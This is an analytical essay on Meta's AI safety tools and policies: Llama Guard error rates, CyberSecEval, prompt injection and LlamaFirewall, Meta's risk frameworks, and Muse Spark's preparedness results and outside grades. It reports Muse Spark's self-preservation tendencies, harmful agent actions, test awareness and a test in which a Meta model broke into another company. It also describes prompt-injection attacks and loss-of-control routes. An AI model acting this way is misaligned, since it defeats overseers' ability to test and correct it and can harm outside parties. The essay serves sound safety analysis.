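Llama Guard 3 covered eight languages, including Hindi and Thai, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. It also added a hazard category for false information about how elections work. Its image-reading version used 13 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry group that writes shared tests for AI. The text versions had one more category, for abuse of code interpreters, the tools a chatbot uses to run programs.

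Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, is a single 12-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, which sends each token to a shared sub-network and to one of several specialised ones. Hugging Face says Meta removed the specialised ones, kept the shared one and trained the result on labelled conversations with up to five images. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 runs on a single graphics processor.

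The model card gives error rates, which NVIDIA reproduces, from Meta's in-house test. They cover replies, not prompts. In English, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, compared with 65% and 14% for version 3. Averaged over seven other languages, Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of unsafe replies, two percentage points fewer than version 3, and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones. A developer who relied on this filter alone in Hindi or Portuguese, for example, should therefore expect it to miss a large share of unsafe replies. Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of unsafe replies when the conversation included one image and 61% when it included several.

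### False alarms when harm is rare

A filter's usefulness also depends on how common harmful prompts are. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and that a filter blocks 90% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. It blocks 90 of the 100 harmful prompts and 396 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 19% of the prompts it blocks are harmful.

In general, if a share *b* of prompts is harmful, the filter catches a share *r* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the share of alarms that are right is

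*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

About 48% of the prompts in Meta's original dataset were harmful, and at that rate about 95% of the same hypothetical filter's alarms would be correct. Results from a test set with so much harmful material are a poor guide to how often a filter would interrupt the customers of an ordinary product. If 1% of prompts were harmful, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of harmless ones for half of its alarms to be correct.

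Llama Guard 4's English rates give a worse result than the illustration. If 1% of 10,000 replies were unsafe, it would catch 69 of the 100 unsafe replies and flag 1,089 safe ones, so about 6% of its alarms would be correct. This figure is rough because the model card weights each category equally, and real traffic would not. A developer can make the filter less strict, but then it misses more unsafe replies. False alarms do less harm if an alarm triggers a second, slower check instead of a refusal.

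### What CyberSecEval measured

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families to measure how often they give honest programmers insecure code and how often they help someone attack a computer.

For the first question, they wrote 189 rules that recognise 50 known kinds of insecure practice in eight programming languages. They ran the rules over open-source code to find real examples of these practices. In some tests, the model saw the ten lines before the flaw and had to continue the code. In others, it received a request for similar code, which another language model had written from the original passage. They then used the same rules to check the tested model's code.

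On average, the models suggested vulnerable code in 30% of cases. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 96% of the flagged outputs were insecure, but the rules had caught only 79% of the insecure ones. If those rates hold for the whole test, the true share was nearer 36% (0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79). Neither figure is the rate for everyday programming, because every case began from code where a human programmer had already made the mistake. Models that were better at coding suggested vulnerable code more often. Bhatt and colleagues speculated that these models had learned insecure coding patterns from their training data along with good ones.

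For the second question, security engineers wrote sentence fragments, and the researchers combined these into requests and had a Llama model vary them. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Another model judged whether each answer would help an attacker. The models tested complied with 53% of the requests, and those specialised in code complied more often.

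That number is harder to interpret than the first. Bhatt and colleagues describe the requests as openly malicious, but their sample fragments include "As a security tester" and a request for "a benign example". Security testers write such prompts, so some of the compliance was probably legitimate help. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on this part but would be useless to defenders.

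Later versions of CyberSecEval added tests for prompt injection and for attacks that a model carries out autonomously. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious coding prompts, calls CyberSecEval the longest-running suite of its kind and counts three papers up to August 2024. In September 2025, a team that included three of Bhatt's co-authors published CyberSOCEval, which measures how well models analyse malware and reason about threats. It tests how useful models are to defenders, which fits Zuckerberg's argument that widely available AI will strengthen them.

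### Prompt injection and LlamaFirewall

In *Announcing Purple Llama*, Simon Willison's main criticism of the 2023 launch was that Meta had almost ignored prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, an assistant that summarises email might open a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Willison found one mention of prompt injection, in the accompanying developer guide, which wrongly described it as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions". That describes a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, but the user is usually the victim of a prompt injection. Willison thought prompt injection was far more important than either of CyberSecEval's two subjects, and guessed that Meta had written so little about it because, like everyone else, it didn't know how to fix it.

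Llama Guard does little to stop such attacks, since a request to forward email is not toxic. Meta presented a fuller defense 16 months later in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), a system with three guards that Meta also runs in its own products. PromptGuard 2 is a small, fast classifier that scans incoming text for jailbreaks and injected instructions. Agent Alignment Checks uses a language model to check the agent's written reasoning for signs that it is pursuing someone else's goal instead of the user's. In the email example, it might detect that the user asked for a summary but the agent is planning to send mail. CodeShield inspects code that an agent writes, using fixed rules much as CyberSecEval does. Developers can also add their own scanners.

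The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with instructions injected into the material. Without a guard, 17.6% of the attacks succeeded. According to OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarises the results, PromptGuard 2 alone let 3.3% of attacks through at a setting that reduced the agent's utility (roughly, its success at its proper tasks) by 3%. At the same reduction in utility, its predecessor let through 5.8%, and three rival detectors let through between 13.7% and 15.4%. In the paper, 1.75% of attacks succeeded when PromptGuard 2 was combined with the alignment checks.

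A tenfold reduction is valuable, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 1.75% chance of success, 40 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and benchmark attacks don't adapt to the defence as a person would. Willison's guess was evidently a good one, and Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving "the absence of deterministic solutions" as a reason for building a last line of defence.

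All these detection rates come from Meta itself. Mozilla.ai, which builds open-source AI tools, tested openly available guard models on agents in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and found some of them promising. It also pointed out that most such models check a system's inputs and outputs, while an agent passes a lot of untrusted data around inside the system. Agent Alignment Checks is meant to monitor this internal activity, though Meta still called it experimental.

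### Safeguards that a user can leave off

Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall are separate programs that run alongside a model, so anyone who downloads the weights can choose not to install these safeguards. CyberSecEval blocks nothing and helps only if a developer acts on its results.

Meta's case for the project never depended on making the tools mandatory. Meta said in its launch post that they would "level the playing field" for developers who want to deploy AI responsibly, and a small company that cannot afford its own moderation team gains from a free filter. The filter can also restrain that company's malicious customers, because they cannot switch off software on its server. It does nothing to stop someone who runs the model on their own machine to cause harm, which is the case critics of open weights worry about most.

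LlamaFirewall suits open release better than a filter for weapon instructions does, because it protects the person who installs it. An agent's owner is harmed when a malicious email hijacks the agent, and so has good reason to leave the guard on. Someone running an open model to get weapon instructions, by contrast, would have to install the filter meant to stop them.

Purple Llama's tools were still available in 2026, after Meta had moved on to its Muse models. Meta's developer site listed "Llama Protections" under safety on a page titled *Muse Spark 1.3*. It is less clear whether Meta is still developing the tools. Llama Guard 4, which Meta designed to accompany Llama 4, and LlamaFirewall both date from 2025.

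For Muse, Meta has relied more on safeguards inside the model. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the first Muse Spark, a closed model, would probably count as "high risk" for chemistry and biology without protection. Meta filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse, and put guardrails around the finished system. Only the first two safeguards can remain when someone downloads the weights. Filtering is probably more durable than refusal training, because fine-tuning can undo refusals fairly easily but has to supply knowledge that the model never learned.

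After giving Muse Spark Open extra safety training, Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card for a smaller model, describes in more detail how Meta trains such behaviour. The model learns from curated examples of correct conduct, including how to handle injected instructions and permissions. Reinforcement learning then penalises violations and rewards help with legitimate requests.

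Even after this training, 28.4% of attacks on Glimmer succeeded on a variant of AgentDojo, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma 4 and 40.3% for Qwen3.6, two open models of similar size. In the card, Meta "strongly" recommends that developers add their own guardrails, such as asking a person to confirm any action that an agent cannot reverse. The files Meta released with Glimmer include compressed copies of the weights and a small companion model that speeds up text generation, but no safety filter.

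## Meta's rules for dangerous models, and the grades from outside reviewers

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users do not have to install Meta's filters, so Meta's best chance to prevent harm from an open model is before release. In 2024, Meta signed a voluntary safety pledge with other leading AI companies. In February 2025, it published its first rules for deciding whether to release a model, the *Frontier AI Framework*. Meta replaced them with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026.

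### From a catastrophe to a decision

Both versions start with a disaster Meta wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. Meta's staff, sometimes with outside experts, then write "threat scenarios" that describe how the disaster could happen, and list the abilities a model would need to help cause it. Meta considers only outcomes to which it can trace a plausible path, and which would be catastrophic, new, and either immediate or beyond repair. This excludes harms that build up slowly, which Meta says it deals with elsewhere.

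Meta next tests the model, usually without safeguards and with useful tools, to learn the most it could do. Two executives use the results to assign a risk level: moderate or lower, high, or critical. Meta then adds safeguards, attacks them as a capable adversary might, and judges how much risk remains. Finally, the executives can approve the model, ask for more tests, or demand more protection.

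The hacking tests show how this works. A model first tries simple exercises, each with a single target and few defences. If it solves at least 75% of any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high and moves on to harder tests. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt solves an exercise at least once in ten with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰,

which reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%. The first stage is therefore a sensitive alarm that should seldom miss a capable model. The high rating stands if the model then does something like breaking into a realistic corporate network, from start to finish, without setting off the standard alarms.

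### What changed in April 2026

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyber; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| What makes a model critical | It would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Developing it further could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deploying it would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
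| Measure at critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Measure at high | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Measure at moderate | Release | Deploy |
| Who decides | "A leadership team" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Promised publications | Model cards, research papers | Preparedness reports, a model specification |

The 2026 version makes it easier for a model to count as dangerous. Meta (2025) defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model, so a dangerous model could avoid a critical rating if a rival's model offered the same help. Under the new standard, "substantially contribute", a model need only be a material factor. Meta made a similar change to its list of outcomes. In 2025 an outcome had to be impossible with "existing tools and resources", which might have included other companies'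 AI. The 2026 wording excludes general-purpose AI from that comparison.

I think the required measures have weakened less than the removal of "stop development" suggests. The 2025 stop applied only while Meta lacked adequate safeguards, and Meta could reclassify a critical model as high if it found that other barriers to the catastrophe remained. In 2026 Meta still promises to continue developing a critical model only after it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It dropped the explicit pause while it investigates, and the table of measures now has a vaguer condition for further development, that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". At the high level, both versions let Meta release a model once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

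In its revised rules, Meta still promises to protect the weights of a critical model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, it does not place this limit on high-risk models, which are less dangerous.

Meta's rules define loss of control, a danger that LeCun dismissed, as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta assesses whether a model could defeat two means of control, testing before release and monitoring during use, and does not try to list the disasters that might follow. A model could defeat the testing, for example, by recognising a test and behaving better during it. Meta leaves other possibilities, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, to future research.

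Naming the people who decide makes it clearer whom to blame, but it does not make them independent. Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, runs the division that builds the models and has to approve each deployment. The Director of Alignment and Risk works under him. Zuckerberg later promised to give independent directors a role in release criteria, which would add a check that the April rules lack.

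### Open release under the rules

In the 2025 version of its rules, Meta wrote that it intended to "continue to openly release models". The 2026 version omits this statement and lists open release as one of five kinds of deployment, alongside internal use and closed products. The same risk levels apply to all five, but the tests differ. For open weights, Meta says it will consider attackers who retrain the model, and will itself train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. This is the right test, but Meta gives no figure for how much retraining a safeguard must withstand.

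By October 2026 Meta was using a document with another name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open cites the framework's thresholds but does not explain how they differ from the April thresholds. Meta published the weights with a model card but no full evaluation report. Under the April rules, a preparedness report should come out "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". When the weights are open, a late report can reveal a serious problem only after people have downloaded the model.

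### What Meta found in Muse Spark

The closed model Muse Spark was the first to go through the April process. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates its chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, partly because the model did substantially better than human experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Meta rated the cyber and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower even without safeguards.

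| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of dangerous biology requests (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% |
| Success of adaptive jailbreaks (StrongREJECT v2) | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Success of prompt injection (AgentDojo) | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Harmful actions as an agent (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% |

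The biology comparison favors Meta because the company tested Muse Spark inside its own product, with the product's extra protections, but tested other companies' models through APIs that lacked some of those companies' protections. Still, Muse Spark's 98% refusal rate is far above the standard in Meta's rules, which give 80% as an example of an acceptable rate on this test and 40% when someone attacks the safeguards. The 40% figure seems very low for biological weapons. If each attack had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 84% of the time.

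Meta was less cautious in its public summary, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which claimed "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". In the full report, Meta acknowledged gaps in resistance to jailbreaks, prompt injection and misuse of agents, though it noted that many of the agent tests assumed tools its product did not yet offer. Meta used almost the same phrase about safeguards for Muse Spark Open in October, so readers can't infer much about a full report from the phrase alone.

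Muse Spark's result for harmful actions as an agent deserves more attention than Meta gave it. In controlled tests, the model showed some tendency to preserve itself and resist being discontinued. It scored 47.7%, just under the 50% that Meta's rules give as an example of the highest acceptable score. Two of its three rivals scored zero. Meta dated the rules 7 April 2026 and announced the Muse Spark results the next day, so it may well have known the score when it chose the limit. Meta judged the overall risk acceptable largely because the model lacked the skill to do much damage. For example, Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden goal while doing another task well.

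Muse Spark's test results are also harder to trust because its output often identified the task as a possible test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the highest rate of this test awareness it had observed. In Meta's own tests, the output mentioned a possible test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found signs that test awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, and none of the three measured dangerous capabilities. That is somewhat reassuring, but Meta concedes that it cannot rule out a model capable enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

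Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that users would not have the weights, and it postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help experts create new kinds of biological weapon. Both choices are defensible for a closed chatbot, but the report therefore has little evidence that releasing the model's weights would have been safe.

Meta has reported on later versions, as planned. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the added risk of a version that coordinates several agents and reasons for longer. Meta also assessed Muse Spark 1.1 under the same framework.

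### A test that reached another company

In August 2026 CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and Meta confirmed that the model had entered the company's systems. In April Meta had judged Muse Spark less capable at hacking than rival models. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the exercises in Cybench, a standard set, on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. It solved none of the harder scenarios in another set.

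The rating concerned attacks that cause mass casualties or significant financial loss, so the incident does not prove it wrong. But the incident does point to a weakness in the rules, because Meta sorts models mainly by what they could do once deployed, and this one reached a real company before testing was over. Meta had listed loss of containment as an emerging risk but considered the science too immature to set a threshold for it. The April rules do require Meta to update a model's preparedness report promptly after a major incident.

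### How the AI Safety Index grades Meta

The best-known outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, had criticised Zuckerberg's essay. Its staff gather public documents and send each company a survey, which Meta and four others answered. Seven outside experts then grade the companies, though not every expert grades every domain. They follow written standards but choose how much each indicator counts. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the domains.

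| Edition | Meta's overall grade |
|---|---|
| 2024 | F |
| Summer 2025 | D |
| Winter 2025 | D (1.10) |
| July 2026 | D+ (1.32) |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest edition, well behind third-place Google DeepMind, which scored 2.01. No company scored higher than a C+.

| Domain, July 2026 | Meta | Best grade of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | D- | B- |
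| Safety frameworks | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | D+ | B+ |

Meta only just earned its D+, which begins at 1.3. If five experts graded a domain and one of them had marked Meta a full letter lower, its overall score would have fallen by about 0.03, leaving it with a D instead of a D+. The rise of 0.22 since winter is more robust, since it would take about seven such changes to cancel it.

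Much of the improvement seems to come from the April documents. The reviewers praised the threat modelling in Meta's new framework and noted that Meta had done more internal and external testing. They also welcomed that Meta had addressed loss of control for the first time, but still gave Meta and five other companies an F for existential safety.

The reviewers faulted Meta for retreating from its pledge to pause, and they criticized Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the same thing. The criticism of Meta is fair with regard to the explicit pause, although the condition for resuming work changed less. They also complained that Meta does not disclose its thresholds, which is only partly right, because the April rules contain several numbers. A stronger complaint is that those rules give the board no power over deployment.

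Meta's record on whistleblowing lowered its governance grade. The reviewers thought its written policy was reasonable but objected that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases. On information sharing, Meta had published neither its system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives) nor a specification of how its models should behave, though it had promised the specification in April.

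In the current harms domain, one reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. The reviewers also mentioned incidents with chatbots that acted as sexual companions. Another indicator in this domain measures whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, which Meta could not do for the Llama models already in circulation.

### How much the grades are worth

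Some of the grades look harsh. On the index's scale, a D for risk assessment means fragmented work and no external review, but Meta's report on Muse Spark runs to more than 150 pages, and Apollo Research and several other outside groups tested the model. The testers' independence is less certain, because Meta did not disclose its financial or commercial ties to them, and one of them was Scale AI, which Wang co-founded.

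The index also contains at least one contradiction. Its summary says Meta's bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults) cover catastrophic risks, but the Future of Life Institute's own grading sheet says they cover only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. Readers can find this error only because the institute publishes the evidence it gives to the panel, which is a good reason to trust the sheets more than the summary.

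The institute's politics matter too, because it chooses both the indicators and the panel. It wants a pause in advanced AI development, and one indicator rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The panel includes Stuart Russell, LeCun's opponent in the 2019 debate. The Future of Life Institute quotes him in the latest edition as saying that companies plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The experts do not work for the companies they grade, and the institute says it checked them for conflicts of interest. But it keeps their individual grades secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel agreed about Meta or was sharply divided.

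Comparisons between editions need care. The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both are in the domain where Meta did worst apart from existential safety. The panel also gained a member. Because the evidence is mostly public, the index partly measures how much a company discloses, so Meta's long April report probably improved its standing whether or not the company had become safer.

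Other raters offer limited independent confirmation. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' published safety frameworks, designed the index's indicators for that domain and supplied underlying evidence, although the index's panel does its own scoring. If both organisations criticised Meta's framework, their judgments would rest partly on the same test. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much developers disclose about their models, so a high score there would not show that a model was safe.

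The July grades were also out of date within weeks. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, when Muse Spark was still a closed model and nobody had reported a Meta model breaking into another company. Meta has since published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, so the next panel can use a model that anyone can retrain to judge Meta's protection against fine-tuning.
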